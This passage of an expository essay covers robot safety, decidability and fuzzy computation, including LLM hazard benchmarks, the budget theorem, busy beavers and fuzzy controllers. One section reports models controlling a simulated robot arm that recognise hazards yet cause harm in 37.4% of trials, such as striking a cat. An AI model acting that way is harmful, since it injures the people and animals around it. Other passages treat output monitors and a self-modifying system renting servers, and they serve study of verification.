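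*Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (Oka, 2025) tested 13 language models on a text version of the frame problem. The models received ten facts about a city, such as a broken-down car and flowers in a park, and had to say which ones mattered for choosing a route to the library. They then had to revise the route when a path closed. OpenAI's o3 scored highest, averaging 53.6 points out of 60, while several small models scored 10 or less. GPT-4o, one of the models tested, graded all the answers. Like R2D1, the models had to sort relevant facts from irrelevant ones, but they had only ten facts and worked without the threat of a bomb.

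*ProRAC* (Wu and Liu, 2025) used longer problems, with sequences of up to 19 actions in simple worlds of blocks, crates and trucks. It matched the errors of 2024 models to the frame, ramification and qualification problems. For instance, a model would move a block to the table without marking the block underneath as uncovered. Scores often rose when the model updated the whole state after each action. On questions about the effects of actions in one of these worlds, GPT-4o's score rose from 45.5% to 91.3%, but GPT-4o mini sometimes did worse with this method.

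In both studies, the text supplied the facts, but a robot has to notice them for itself. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models, which process both images and text, by having them search a simulated home for hazards. The best model scored about 34.7% on a measure that combines the accuracy of its reports with the share of hazards it found, while a human inspector scored 98.0%. The models' main fault was missing hazards, not raising false alarms.

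*Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the newest test, examines whether models that recognize a hazard also act on that knowledge. Twelve vision-language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, controlled a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. When the researchers only asked whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve models labelled it risky in more than 87% of cases. When the models controlled the arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused because of the danger in more than 70% of trials. Across all twelve models, the robot caused harm in 37.4% of trials. In another 35.3%, the model neither refused safely nor caused harm, mostly because it failed at the task.

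In one scene, the instruction was to close a microwave, but a cat was in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra identified the risk when asked about it. When it controlled the arm, it planned to avoid the cat but still hit the animal.

More often, in 48.7% of the harmful trials, the model's notes never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Harm was most common in scenes with a risk of poisoning, such as those where the robot had to put medicine within a baby's reach; it occurred in 61.1% of those trials. These models resemble R1, which knew where the bomb was but did not use that fact. Reminding the models that the people and animals in the images were living beings reduced the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%, but asking them to reason briefly before acting made almost no difference.

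These results suggest that learned common sense has helped more with writing the list than with using it in time. They come from a simulator that checked for dangerous arrangements of objects, not injuries, and the robot should have refused every hazardous task. Chang and colleagues also took their hazards from safety standards and insurance surveys, so they tested the models only on dangers that people had already listed. Such a test can hardly avoid this limit, because its designers have to think of a hazard before they can build it into a scene.

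## Deadlines, finite memory and experiments on random programs

A robot's computer has a finite amount of memory, and its designers know how much. Every question about what the computer will do is therefore decidable. This is the most common objection to applying the undecidability proofs to robots, since those proofs assume unlimited memory. But decidability helps much less than it seems to.

### A computer with finite memory

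A computer with m bits of memory, including the part that records which instruction comes next, has at most 2ᵐ states, because each bit is 0 or 1. Without new input, each state determines the next one. After 2ᵐ steps, the computer must have either stopped or returned to an earlier state, and in the second case it will repeat the same cycle forever. A checker can therefore run a program for 2ᵐ steps, and if the program has not done anything forbidden by then, it never will.

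A robot that returns to an earlier state is not trapped in a cycle, because its next sensor reading may be different. Whether it can ever issue a dangerous command is still decidable if each reading has a fixed number of bits. The shortest series of readings that leads to such a command never returns the computer to an earlier state, because cutting out the detour would give a shorter series. A computer with m bits of memory has only 2ᵐ states, so this series must contain fewer than 2ᵐ readings, and a checker can try every series up to that length.

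The trouble is that 2ᵐ, the number of states that m bits allow, grows very quickly. Three bits allow 8 states, but one kilobyte, or 8,192 bits, allows 2⁸¹⁹², which is about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Even 50 bytes allow more states than the 10¹²⁰ operations in Lloyd's estimate for the whole universe.

Still, 2ᵐ is only an upper limit. A program that uses its kilobyte to count to ten passes through very few of the possible states, and a checker that detects this can finish at once. Memory is less of an obstacle than time. For a program without input, a checker needs only a copy of the program's m bits and about another m bits to count steps, although Melo and colleagues write that checking a finite computer would take a much larger one. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always correct cannot use much less than m bits.

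### What a deadline changes

Engineers seldom need to know what a program will do over 2ᵐ steps. They might instead ask whether it will open the safe within T steps, where T could be a million. Running the program for T steps answers this, but we would like a faster answer from a checker that reads the program's text and finds a shortcut.

Pérez-Acle's budget theorem shows that no checker can do this for every program and always be right. Let D be a checker that takes a program's text and the number T, and outputs "permitted" or "forbidden". We can write a program that contains a copy of D and does the following:

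1. It reconstructs its own text, which programs can do by a standard technique.
2. It runs D on that text and T, with no outward effect.
3. If D outputs "permitted", it opens the safe. If D outputs "forbidden", it stops and leaves the safe closed.

If the program finishes all this within T steps, D's answer about it is wrong. D can be right only by taking so long that the program runs out of time.

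Suppose T is 1,000,000 and running D inside another program takes twice as many steps as running it directly. If D needs 400,000 steps, the program has D's answer after about 800,000 and has time to do the opposite. If D needs 600,000 steps, the program is still running D at step 1,000,000 with the safe closed, so D can correctly output "permitted". D must therefore take about 500,000 steps or more. In general, on ordinary computers, it must take at least T divided by some constant.

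The program can be short and still be hard to check. The only part of its text that grows with T is the number T itself, and a budget of a billion steps takes 30 bits to write down. If we set T to 2ᵐ, the theorem gives a program about m bits long on which an always-correct checker needs a number of steps proportional to 2ᵐ.

Pérez-Acle also built such programs for eight checkers, with budgets from 8 to 1,024 steps. The checker that ran each program for the full budget was always right. One that ran it for half the budget was always wrong, because the program opened the safe two steps after the checker had finished. Checkers that searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction or tossed a coin were also wrong every time.

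A fast check in advance must therefore sometimes be wrong or give no answer. But the theorem is about the number of steps rather than the time they take, so a checker on a computer a hundred times faster than the robot's could still finish first. The theorem also applies to the worst case rather than to average running times, and it depends on a program that contains a copy of its own checker.

### Machines built to halt

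Besides building AI systems from proven parts, Melo and colleagues want to make halting a design rule.

An ordinary neural network already halts, because it passes its input through a fixed number of layers and each layer does a fixed amount of arithmetic. If the input has L bits, one could in principle run the network on all 2ᴸ inputs and have a "judge" program accept or reject each output. Melo and colleagues call this check decidable but intractable. Even a black-and-white image of 32 by 32 pixels has 1,024 bits, so there are about 10³⁰⁸ possible inputs to check.

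They also claim that if halting is decidable for a system, its other non-trivial properties are decidable too, including alignment. The claim is true if the input length has a fixed limit, as it does for their network. Without that limit the claim is false, as Englert and colleagues' Proposition 10 showed for software that always finishes quickly.

The limit on a robot's input depends on how long it runs. If it takes ten readings a second, each of 1,000 bits, it receives 288 million bits in an eight-hour shift. If its memory is wiped after each shift, the number of possible shifts is finite, but nobody could check them all. Melo and colleagues recognize that a language model with a cap on the length of its output always halts, but an agent that keeps calling the model may not. They suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state, and keeping the number of possibilities to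 something like 2⁸⁰ instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰. A computer that checked a billion cases per second would still take about 38 million years to check 2⁸⁰ of them.

They also suggest giving the system an objective that subtracts a growing penalty for time, so that it eventually gains nothing by continuing. This guarantees halting only if the system pursues that objective, and the paper starts from the problem that a trained system may not pursue the objective its designers specified. A counter that stops the program doesn't depend on the system's objectives.

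Their most practical proposal avoids the search. The judge checks each output just before it takes effect and replaces any output it rejects with a safe default. For example, a limiter can reduce every speed command above 1 m/s to 1 m/s, which guarantees that no command exceeds that limit, whatever the network does and however many inputs there are. Such a judge is a monitor in Amer and colleagues' sense, so it would still have to predict harm to enforce a rule about it. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge.

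### All finite machines and one finite machine

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that restricting AI to finite, halting machines does not make its safety verifiable. The argument depends on a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 about finite structures, which are finite collections of objects with specified relations between them.

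For any Turing machine, one can write a logical sentence that describes a complete record of a halting run, with a row for each step and a column for each square of the tape. Some finite structure fits this description exactly when the machine halts, so an algorithm that could tell, for every sentence, whether any finite structure fits it would decide the halting problem. So no algorithm can tell, for every sentence, whether it is true of all finite structures.

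Gumbau Mezquita treats each finite structure as a possible hardware configuration, and concludes that no algorithm can certify safety across all of them. But Trakhtenbrot's theorem applies only when the structures can be arbitrarily large. Gumbau Mezquita also states that exhaustive search settles the question for any single fixed structure, although the search may be impossibly long, as it is for chess. The theorem therefore does not apply to a hospital robot with one computer of m bits, or to a manufacturer's whole range if none of its robots has more than m bits.

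The paper replies that a self-improving system may turn itself into a different configuration. That matters if the system can acquire more memory, for instance by renting servers. If it cannot, and its program is stored in the same m bits, every version it could rewrite itself into is already among the 2ᵐ states, so a search through those states also covers self-modification.

Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether a safety property will survive the system's next change to itself, and concludes that lasting certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they compute. This does not follow, because a proof about one system may still be possible even if no method works for all of them. Suppose a robot can rewrite its map of the building but not the limiter on its speed. Its behaviour may change with every new map, but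 the speed limit always holds. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid the theorem, though it makes the system somewhat less able to improve.

### Tests on 2.2 million random programs

These theorems leave open how often a program is hard to judge. To get some idea, Pérez-Acle generated 200,000 random programs at each of eleven lengths, from 4 to 24 instructions. The instructions were simple, such as adding 1 to a number, jumping to another line, publishing a number or opening the safe.

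Only 1.6% of the programs were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program among the shortest ones but missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs among the longest. For the longest programs, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 64-step test missed two unsafe programs in the whole experiment, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. At every program length, half of the unsafe programs had opened the safe by the sixth step.

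The zero is limited evidence for two reasons. Pérez-Acle left out of the error counts any program whose behaviour none of the methods could settle, and these might include programs that open the safe only after a very long run. The experiment also made long delays unlikely, because the largest number an instruction could contain was 7. In one of Pérez-Acle's examples, a program counts down from d and then acts at step 2d + 3. Starting from 7, it acts at step 17, but starting from 63, it acts at step 129, just after a 128-step test has ended. However long the test is, a large enough starting number will delay the action until after it ends.

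The program that searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture passed every test up to a million steps, having checked the even numbers up to about two million. A similar program, based on the false claim that every square is below one million, failed at step 1,001.

Longer tests did not help with another rule, which required a program to publish the same sequence of numbers whichever of two secrets it received. A robot might similarly have to make the same rounds whatever a patient's confidential diagnosis. Some programs published the same endless sequence in both cases but at different speeds. Wherever the test stopped, one run had published more numbers than the other, so the test wrongly rejected the program. It rejected up to 0.37% of the compliant programs this way, and the share did not fall when the test was lengthened from 64 to 4,096 steps.

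### Deciding almost every program

A theorem seems to support the impression that hard programs are rare. In *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one*, Hamkins and Miasnikov (2013) consider Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. They prove that a fast algorithm can decide halting for a share of n-state programs that approaches 100% as n grows.

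The algorithm runs a program on a blank tape for at most n steps. If the machine halts or its head runs off the left end of the tape before any internal state repeats, the algorithm reports what happened. Otherwise it gives no answer.

It works because a random program with a great many states usually enters a new state at each of its early steps. Each time it does, it is as likely to move the head left as right, so the head follows a random walk. The head starts at the left end of the tape, so about half of all programs run off the tape on their first step, and about five-eighths do so within three steps. George Pólya proved that such a walk is certain to reach the edge eventually. With enough states, nearly every program therefore runs off the tape before it repeats a state or halts.

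So the theorem is in effect about programs that crash. It doesn't show that an algorithm can predict useful programs, since those make up a vanishing share of the total. Hamkins and Miasnikov point out that almost every C++ program would do nothing if we counted every text with a syntax error as a program that does nothing. The proof fails if the tape is endless in both directions, and they leave open whether the result holds for such machines. For these, they prove only that an algorithm can decide halting for some fixed share of programs, such as the roughly 13.5% that contain no instruction to halt.

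"Almost all" also depends on how we number the programs. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set of numbers "almost decidable" if, roughly, an algorithm can settle membership on a recognizable set of cases whose share of the numbers up to N approaches 100% as N grows. But we can make any undecidable question almost decidable by renumbering. For example, we can give program k the new number 2ᵏ and let every other number stand for a program that stops at once. The original programs are now extremely rare, but deciding whether they stop is as hard as before.

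### Busy beavers

Small programs can also run for a long time. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that an n-state, two-symbol Turing machine can take before halting when it starts on a blank tape. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) reports the proof that the fifth is 47,176,870. The machine that runs this long has a table of only ten entries. A tester who gave up after 40 million steps would have seen no sign that it was about to halt.

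The proof had to cover all of the nearly 17 trillion five-state machines. By skipping machines that duplicate the behaviour of others, the team reduced the number to 181,385,789. General methods settled all but 13 of these, and each of the 13 needed its own proof. One of them starts repeating itself only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take over 10³⁵ years, so nobody could have found the cycle by running the machine step by step.

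In these figures, as in Pérez-Acle's experiment, hard cases are rare, but a few of them can take a lot of work. The five-state record dates from 1989, and nobody proved until 2024 that no machine beats it.

The problem is much harder with six states. Blanchard and colleagues give a lower limit for S(6) that is a tower of 2s, each the exponent of the one below. The tower's height is itself the value of a tower of 65,536 twos. The bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)* page lists the exact value as unsolved. To find it, mathematicians will have to understand a machine called Antihydra, which turned up in a search through small machines and was not designed to pose a hard problem. As Brubaker explains in *why busy beaver hunters fear the antihydra*, its behaviour resembles the Collatz conjecture, which concerns what happens if we keep halving a number when it is even, and tripling it and adding 1 when it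 is odd.

### Whether random programs resemble engineered ones

Pérez-Acle warns that the 1.6% and the error rates would be different if the programs were generated another way. Some engineered programs are easier to judge than random ones, and some are harder.

Engineers write programs that other people can follow, and in safety-critical work they often put a fixed limit on every loop. Length alone may not be a great problem either. Among the random programs with 4 instructions, 99% of the unsafe ones had opened the safe by step 3. With 24 instructions, they had done so by step 21, and the increase was roughly in line with length. If that trend continued, which nobody has tested, the figure for a program of a million instructions would be about 900,000 steps, which a modern processor could run in about a millisecond.

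The simplest way to certify a program as safe is to check that the forbidden instruction appears nowhere in it. When Pérez-Acle tried this on complete collections of very small finite machines, the check approved 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. It would approve no useful mobile robot, because the program needs instructions for driving, and those same instructions can drive the robot into someone.

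Testing also changes which faults remain, because engineers correct the programs that fail. Suppose they applied the 16-step test to Pérez-Acle's programs and threw out every program that failed. The remaining unsafe programs would all act after step 16, so repeating the test would find none of them. The engineers could not use the first test's low error rate to work out how much longer the next test needs to be.

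Unlike the random programs, engineered ones are also full of deliberate delays, such as timers, calendars and counters of hours in service. Suppose a robot's clock counts hundredths of a second in a variable with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. The clock will overflow after a little more than 248 days of continuous running. A month of trials would not reveal the fault, but an engineer reading the code could find it with one division.

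## Fuzzy algorithms as forecasters

A robot rarely needs an exact forecast. To pass a bed safely, it has to detect that the bed is close, but the difference between a gap of 1.20 m and one of 1.21 m matters little. Fuzzy algorithms suit such rough judgments because their conditions can hold to a degree instead of being either true or false. Some theorists have also argued that fuzzy algorithms are more powerful than ordinary ones and can even solve the halting problem.

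### Degrees of membership

An ordinary set either contains an object or does not. In *Fuzzy Sets* (1965), the electrical engineer Lotfi Zadeh proposed sets to which an object can belong partly, with a grade of membership from 0 to 1. For the set of numbers "much greater than 1", he suggested grades of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. Zadeh called such an assignment precise but subjective, since someone else could choose other grades.

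Grades combine by simple rules. If a bed is "near" to degree 0.7, it is "not near" to degree 0.3. If it is also "moving" to degree 0.4, it is "near and moving" to the smaller degree, 0.4, and "near or moving" to the larger, 0.7.

Zadeh extended the idea to algorithms in a 1968 paper. According to Syropoulos's *A (Basis for a) Philosophy of a Theory of Fuzzy Computation* (2016), the paper described what a fuzzy algorithm might be without defining one. Zadeh's *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (1973) defined a fuzzy algorithm as an ordered list of instructions that may include fuzzy ones, such as "if x is small then y is large".

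Although it looks like a probability, a degree of truth measures how well a vague term applies. Suppose a robot knows that a bed is exactly 1.2 m away and rates it "near" to degree 0.53. A better sensor would not change that number, which is neither 0 nor 1 only because "near" has no sharp boundary. By contrast, if there is a 53% chance that someone is standing behind a door, opening the door settles whether anyone is there.

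Degrees of truth also combine differently from probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Fuzzy Logic* gives the example of sunshine at noon tomorrow and rain at midnight. If each has a probability of 50%, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 50%, depending on how the two events are related. But the degree of truth of "A and B" depends only on the degrees of A and B.

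### A speed controller with two rules

Zadeh expected social scientists to take up fuzzy sets, but engineers did so first. Seising (2011) recounts in *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages* that Mamdani and Assilian built the first fuzzy controller in the 1970s, for a small steam engine. Their success set off a boom that began in Japan.

A hospital robot could use a fuzzy controller to choose its speed from its distance to the nearest obstacle. Let the degree of "near" be 1 up to 0.5 m, fall in a straight line to 0 at 2 m, and stay at 0 beyond that. "Far" is the complement of "near". The controller has two rules:

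- If the obstacle is near, drive at 0.2 m/s.
- If the obstacle is far, drive at 1.0 m/s.

At 1.2 m, the degree of "near" is (2 − 1.2) / 1.5, or about 0.53, so the degree of "far" is about 0.47. Both rules apply in part, so the controller averages their speeds, weighted by these degrees: 0.53 × 0.2 + 0.47 × 1.0 ≈ 0.57 m/s.

The controller computes an ordinary, precise function of its input. For any distance d between 0.5 m and 2 m, the speed is about 0.533d − 0.067, and an engineer could program that formula instead of using the words "near" and "far". A fuzzy forecaster also computes an ordinary function of its input, so by Legg's lemma some simple sequence makes every one of its forecasts wrong. Pérez-Acle's budget theorem likewise applies to a fuzzy program that checks other programs.

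The fuzzy rules make the robot's speed change smoothly, so a sensor error of 1 cm changes it by about 0.005 m/s. If the robot instead switched abruptly from 0.2 m/s to 1.0 m/s at 1.25 m, the same error near that distance could change its speed by 0.8 m/s, and the robot might jerk back and forth between the two speeds.

Averaging is not always sensible, though. If a person is directly ahead, one rule may give a steering angle of 30° to the left and another 30° to the right. Either turn would avoid the person, but their average is to drive straight on. The designer has to notice such conflicts and add a rule for choosing a side.

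### Fuzzy Turing machines and the halting problem

The claim of extra power concerns an imaginary device, the fuzzy Turing machine. In *Fuzzy Turing Machines Revised*, Wiedermann (2001) starts from a Turing machine that may have several permitted moves in the same situation, so its computations can branch. Each move has a degree. The degree of a path combines the degrees of its moves, for example by taking the smallest. The degree to which the machine accepts an input is the highest degree of any path that ends in an accepting state.

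Wiedermann then describes a machine whose input is, in effect, a program P with its own input x. At its first step, the machine branches into two paths:

- A shortcut, with degree 0, accepts at once.
- A simulation, with degree 1, runs P on x and accepts if P halts.

If P halts, both paths accept, and the higher degree is 1. If P runs forever, only the shortcut accepts, so the degree is 0. The degree of acceptance therefore gives the right answer to the halting question in every case, which no ordinary Turing machine can do.

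But nobody can read the answer off the machine while P is still running. At that point the shortcut has accepted with degree 0, and the simulation may or may not accept later with degree 1, so an observer knows no more than someone who watches an interpreter run P. The machine counts as deciding whether P halts only because the definition refers to the outcome of an endless wait.

Wiedermann recognised this difficulty, noting that the machine does not print the degree and that there is no computable evidence that 0 is correct. He therefore proposed a stricter rule, under which an accepting path counts only if no other path has a higher degree at the same step. The shortcut then cannot count while the simulation is running with degree 1, so a program that runs forever gets no degree. Wiedermann proved that under this rule an ordinary computer can calculate every degree the machine assigns,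 if the degrees are fractions and the method of combining them is computable.

Some researchers still defended the original rule, including Wiedermann, who published a paper on its "super-Turing" power in 2004. Bedregal and Figueira (2008), in *On the computing power of fuzzy Turing machines*, replied that the claim depends on an "unnatural implicit assumption". They also found that fuzzy machines that produce an output, instead of just accepting or rejecting an input, compute exactly the ordinary computable functions. A robot needs a machine that produces an output, because it has to issue a command.

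Bedregal and Figueira also showed that no fuzzy machine is universal, or able to simulate all the others. Ordinary Turing machines do include a universal one, which makes them more convenient in this respect.

Farahani (2017), in *Some Improvements in Fuzzy Turing Machines*, gives a search that can calculate a degree of acceptance in finite time. Suppose degrees multiply along a path and no move has a degree above 0.8. After one move, the search has found an accepting path with degree 0.5, and the best unfinished path has degree 0.8. After three more moves, that path's degree is at most 0.8 × 0.8³, or about 0.41, so it can no longer exceed 0.5 and the search can stop. This reasoning fails for Wiedermann's shortcut, where the accepted degree is 0 and the simulation keeps a degree of 1 however long it runs, so the search can never stop.

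Farahani also added "indeterminacy" states, which detect some endless loops. The states miss programs that keep using more tape and so never repeat themselves, which means the extended machines do not solve the halting problem. The journal version, *Some improvements in fuzzy turing machines*, shows that these machines have the same computing power as ordinary Turing machines.

Syropoulos would not consider this settled. He argues that a fuzzy database is an exact machine handling vague data, and that a theory of fuzzy computation should be about devices whose operations are themselves vague. Nobody has built such a device for a robot. The fuzzy controllers that engineers use run on ordinary digital computers, so they cannot compute anything that those computers cannot.

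### Requirements that hold to a degree

Fuzzy sets are more useful for describing what people want. A hospital might ask for a robot that moves slowly near patients but comes quickly when called. Neither "slowly" nor "quickly" has an exact limit, and the two requirements conflict.

*A Fuzzy Approach to Qualification in Design Exploration* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2017) studies this conflict in a simulated home-care robot. It compares 540 designs, each with its own limits on speed, on the time allowed to reach the user, and on how low the battery can get before recharging. The simulated user wanders at random, with a 20% chance of standing still and a 20% chance of moving in each of four directions.

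The team scored each design in two ways. They used the program PRISM to calculate the probability that the robot, with the best possible controller, would reach its user within the design's limits. They also used fuzzy sets to measure how well those limits satisfied three vague requirements: low collision risk, quick service and low battery use. The lowest of the three degrees became the design's fuzzy score. The team then looked for the design with the best fuzzy score among those with a probability of at least 90%.

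One design shows how the two numbers differ. It allows a speed of 4 units and a service time of 5, with an energy margin of 4. Its fuzzy score is 0.82 if the designer wants a moderately quick response, 0.5 for a fast one and only 0.03 for a very fast one. Only the designer's standard for a quick response changes between the three cases, while the robot, the home and the probability of reaching the user stay the same. The score does not forecast anything, but it makes the designer's judgment explicit so that others can dispute it.

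The 90% is a forecast that depends on the model. A real user does not choose each step at random from five equally likely options. The calculation also assumes an ideal controller, so a real one may do worse.

### Proving things about a rule base

A small set of fuzzy rules is also easier to check than most software. The two-rule speed controller has three straight-line pieces, so one can prove facts about all distances by checking each piece. For instance, one can prove that the speed never exceeds 1.0 m/s and that moving an obstacle further away never makes the robot slow down.

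A check can also find faults. Suppose the robot takes 0.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 1 m/s². From a speed of v, it needs 0.5v + v²/2 metres to stop. At 2 m from a wall it drives at 1.0 m/s and needs 1 m, and at 0.5 m it drives at 0.2 m/s and needs 0.12 m, so it can stop in time from either distance. But the rules never command a speed of zero, so the robot is still driving at 0.2 m/s when it comes within 0.12 m of the wall and can no longer stop in time. Under these rules, a robot that starts 2 m away reaches the wall after about 5.5 seconds. Both rules sound reasonable, but the calculation shows that a third is needed to make the robot stop.

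For larger rule bases, engineers can use a satisfiability solver, a program that searches for an input that violates a stated property. If the solver proves that none exists, the property holds for every input. Many fuzzy controllers suit this method because their outputs are piecewise polynomial functions of the inputs, with finitely many pieces. Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide any question about real numbers that is expressed with polynomials, comparisons and the usual logical terms. Undecidability therefore does not prevent engineers from checking one pass of such a controller, from sensor reading to command, although the calculation may take a very long time.

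*An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (Henry, Dogga and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arnett and colleagues converted a fuzzy controller to polynomial pieces in 2017 and used a solver to prove a property related to its stability. In 2020, they verified a fuzzy system that steers a drone through a safety corridor.

Each command changes the robot's position, which changes the next reading and so the next command. A proof about a single pass therefore does not by itself settle whether the robot ever hits something. That is a reachability question about the controller and its surroundings together, so an engineer has to limit the time horizon, allow for some noise or find a proof for the particular robot.

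### A fuzzy forecast of engine failure

Henry and colleagues built a more ambitious forecaster, which estimates how many more flights a jet engine can make before it fails. It uses the averages of 13 sensor readings taken while the aircraft is cruising. The data came from simulations of 99 engines, each run until it failed.

A single fuzzy system that graded each of 13 sensors as, say, "low", "medium" or "high" would need 3¹³ rules, or about 1.6 million. Henry and colleagues used 411 by arranging small sets of rules in a tree. At the bottom, each set of 27 rules uses readings from three sensors to estimate one aspect of a component's health, such as a compressor's efficiency. Further rules turn these estimates into a degree of damage for each component, then for each of the engine's two shafts, and finally into a number of flights.

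The team fixed the health and damage rules before tuning the rest. Otherwise, the tuning might have turned "compressor damage" into a number that improved the final forecast but no longer described the compressor. Fixing the rules made forecasts less accurate on engines with several faults at once, where the typical error was 8.1 flights, compared with 6.8 when the tuning could also change the damage rules.

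The fuzzy tree, which has 333 adjustable numbers, had a typical error of 11.5 flights on test engines with all kinds of fault. Earlier studies reported errors of 12.5 and 6.2 flights on related data for two neural networks with more than a million adjustable numbers each. Henry and colleagues do not rank the methods, because the studies used different engines and scoring methods.

The tree's structure suggests several properties that might be provable. The forecast should stay between zero and a fixed maximum, more damage should never lengthen it, and a component with a damage degree of 1 should bring it to zero. At least one rule should also apply to every combination of readings. Henry and colleagues explain why they expect these properties to hold, but they did not run a solver.

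Even a complete set of such proofs would not make the forecasts reliable, as the tests on worn fans showed. When the team tuned the tree without any engines whose only fault was in the fan and then tested it on those engines, the typical error rose to 19.6 flights, compared with 10 to 13 for most other kinds of fault left out in this way. The estimated damage rose only part of the way as the engines approached failure, so the forecasts stayed too optimistic. The team had tried all 286 ways of choosing three of the 13 sensors, and none gave a dependable reading of the fan's health. A likely reason, which they did not test, is that the engine's control system holds the fan speed steady during cruising and so hides the wear.

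The property "a damage degree of 1 brings the forecast to zero" would not help here even if it held for every input, because it concerns the damage the tree estimates, and the tree cannot detect this damage. Similarly, the rule base covers every possible reading but not every possible fault. The speed controller has the same weakness. Its degrees of "near" and "far" add up to 1 at every distance, so it always produces a speed. If the laser scanner's beam passes through a glass door and the scanner measures the distance to a wall 5 m away, the controller rates the obstacle as "far" to degree 1 and drives the robot at 1.0 m/s. That degree means only that 5 m counts as fully "far", not that the reading is certain to be right.

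Fuzzy degrees do not give probabilities either. Henry and colleagues describe a damage degree as a position among the worn engines they used as a reference, and have not calibrated it as a fraction of physical damage. The forecast is a single number with no margin of error, so an airline given a forecast of 40 flights cannot tell from it how likely the engine is to fail within 20.

### Heuristics and learned approximations

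People also use "fuzzy" loosely for any method that gives rough answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* distinguishes mathematical fuzzy logic from a broader engineering sense, which covers efficient methods that tolerate imprecision. A slightly looser sense also includes rules of thumb and neural networks. Most people who suggest that a robot could get around undecidability by being less exact probably have these methods in mind.

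They are right that the halting proof does not rule out a method that sometimes errs or abstains, and such a method may do very well on the cases a robot meets. But this does not depend on using degrees. A crisp program that runs P for a million steps and then guesses "never halts" if P is still running also avoids the theorem by accepting errors. A neural network on a digital computer is an ordinary computable function, so it must fail on some cases, as the fuzzy tree does.

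Learned forecasters handle new inputs differently from hand-written rules. A network trained on many images may recognise a bed with a drip stand attached as a kind of bed, without anyone writing a rule for it. But the network also produces an answer when an input is unlike anything in its training data, and that answer may have little evidence behind it.

Many networks also produce numbers that look like probabilities, and engineers have to compare them with results to find out whether they are. If a robot gives a 90% chance on 1,000 occasions that its path will stay clear, the path should stay clear on about 900 of them. Engineers could also compare fuzzy degrees with results. They could record how often a person rated "near" to degree 0.5 steps into the robot's way, and use that frequency as the forecast. The forecast would apply only to conditions like those in which they collected the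 records, so records from a quiet ward would be a poor guide to an emergency department.

Henry and colleagues contrast their tree, which a solver could check, with an unconstrained network of a million adjustable numbers. The two differ mainly in size. Many networks are also made of straight-line pieces, so a solver can in principle check them too, but the number of pieces can be enormous. Specifying what to prove is also harder for a network. "More damage never lengthens the forecast" makes sense for the tree because one of its inner quantities stands for damage, while in most networks no single quantity has such a meaning.

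### When a wrong forecast is tolerable

A forecaster that predicts whether a robot's path is clear can fail by raising a false alarm, missing an obstacle or giving no answer. A false alarm usually delays a hospital robot by only a few seconds, though the delay can matter more if the robot is carrying something urgent or blocks someone who is. A missed obstacle can lead to an injury. An average error rate doesn't show this difference, so a safety case needs separate rates for the two errors. Henry and colleagues allow for a similar imbalance with a score that penalises forecasts more heavily if they predict failure too late.

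Some methods, such as the dReach program of Gao and colleagues, can raise false alarms but never miss a real danger. Their approximate answers are acceptable even when the stakes are high, as long as the model is right. Fuzzy rules and neural networks don't come with this guarantee against missed dangers, so someone has to prove it or build it in.

Abstaining is tolerable if the robot has something safe to do without a forecast, and enough time to do it. Zadeh's paper contains a simple way to decide when to abstain, using two thresholds on the degree of membership in a fuzzy set. For example, the robot might treat a path as clear if it is "clear" to degree 0.9 or more, and as blocked if the degree is 0.3 or less. In between, the path's status is indeterminate, and the robot can slow down or stop. Stopping is usually safe for a robot on a corridor floor, but a drone cannot stop its motors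 in flight, so it needs another manoeuvre that it has already checked. The thresholds do not protect against the glass door, because the path is rated clear to degree 1 and the robot does not abstain.

If the forecaster can miss an obstacle, the robot's safety has to come from something that does not rely on the forecast, such as a monitor that can force a stop. For example, a robot that makes ten forecasts a second makes 288,000 in an eight-hour shift. If one in a million wrongly reports a clear path, that happens about once every three and a half shifts. If a separate safeguard catches all but one in 10,000 of these errors, both fail together about once in 35,000 shifts, or once in 95 years at one shift a day.

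The multiplication is valid only if the two fail independently. A monitor that uses the same laser scanner will miss the same glass door, so adding it hardly changes the risk. A bumper that cuts the power on contact does not share this weakness, though it works well only if the robot is moving slowly enough that the first touch does no harm. The error rate also needs care, because ten readings a second of the same door amount to one repeated test of the forecaster. A million correct forecasts may therefore represent only a few hundred different situations.

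The aviation industry sets conditions for relying on such forecasts. Airlines can get credit for monitoring software in their maintenance plans, which may let them replace some scheduled work. According to Henry and colleagues, an authority must accept that the software is effective and reliable, and the credit is limited to tasks that do not affect safety. The developers of a learned model must state the conditions it is meant for and provide a way to detect inputs outside them. They must also map where the model performs poorly and give explanations that maintenance staff can use. For the fuzzy tree, this map would show that it cannot detect fan wear from cruise readings, so an airline would know to keep inspecting its fans by other means.

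## Experiments with robots that predict the results of their actions

The fuzzy tree of Henry and colleagues forecasts how long an engine will last, but people decide what to do with the forecast. A robot that has to avoid harm by itself must forecast the result of each action it could take and then choose one. Winfield, Blum and Liu (*Towards an Ethical Robot*, 2014) built a robot that does this with a "consequence engine", which simulates the robot and its surroundings while the robot is moving.

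### The consequence engine

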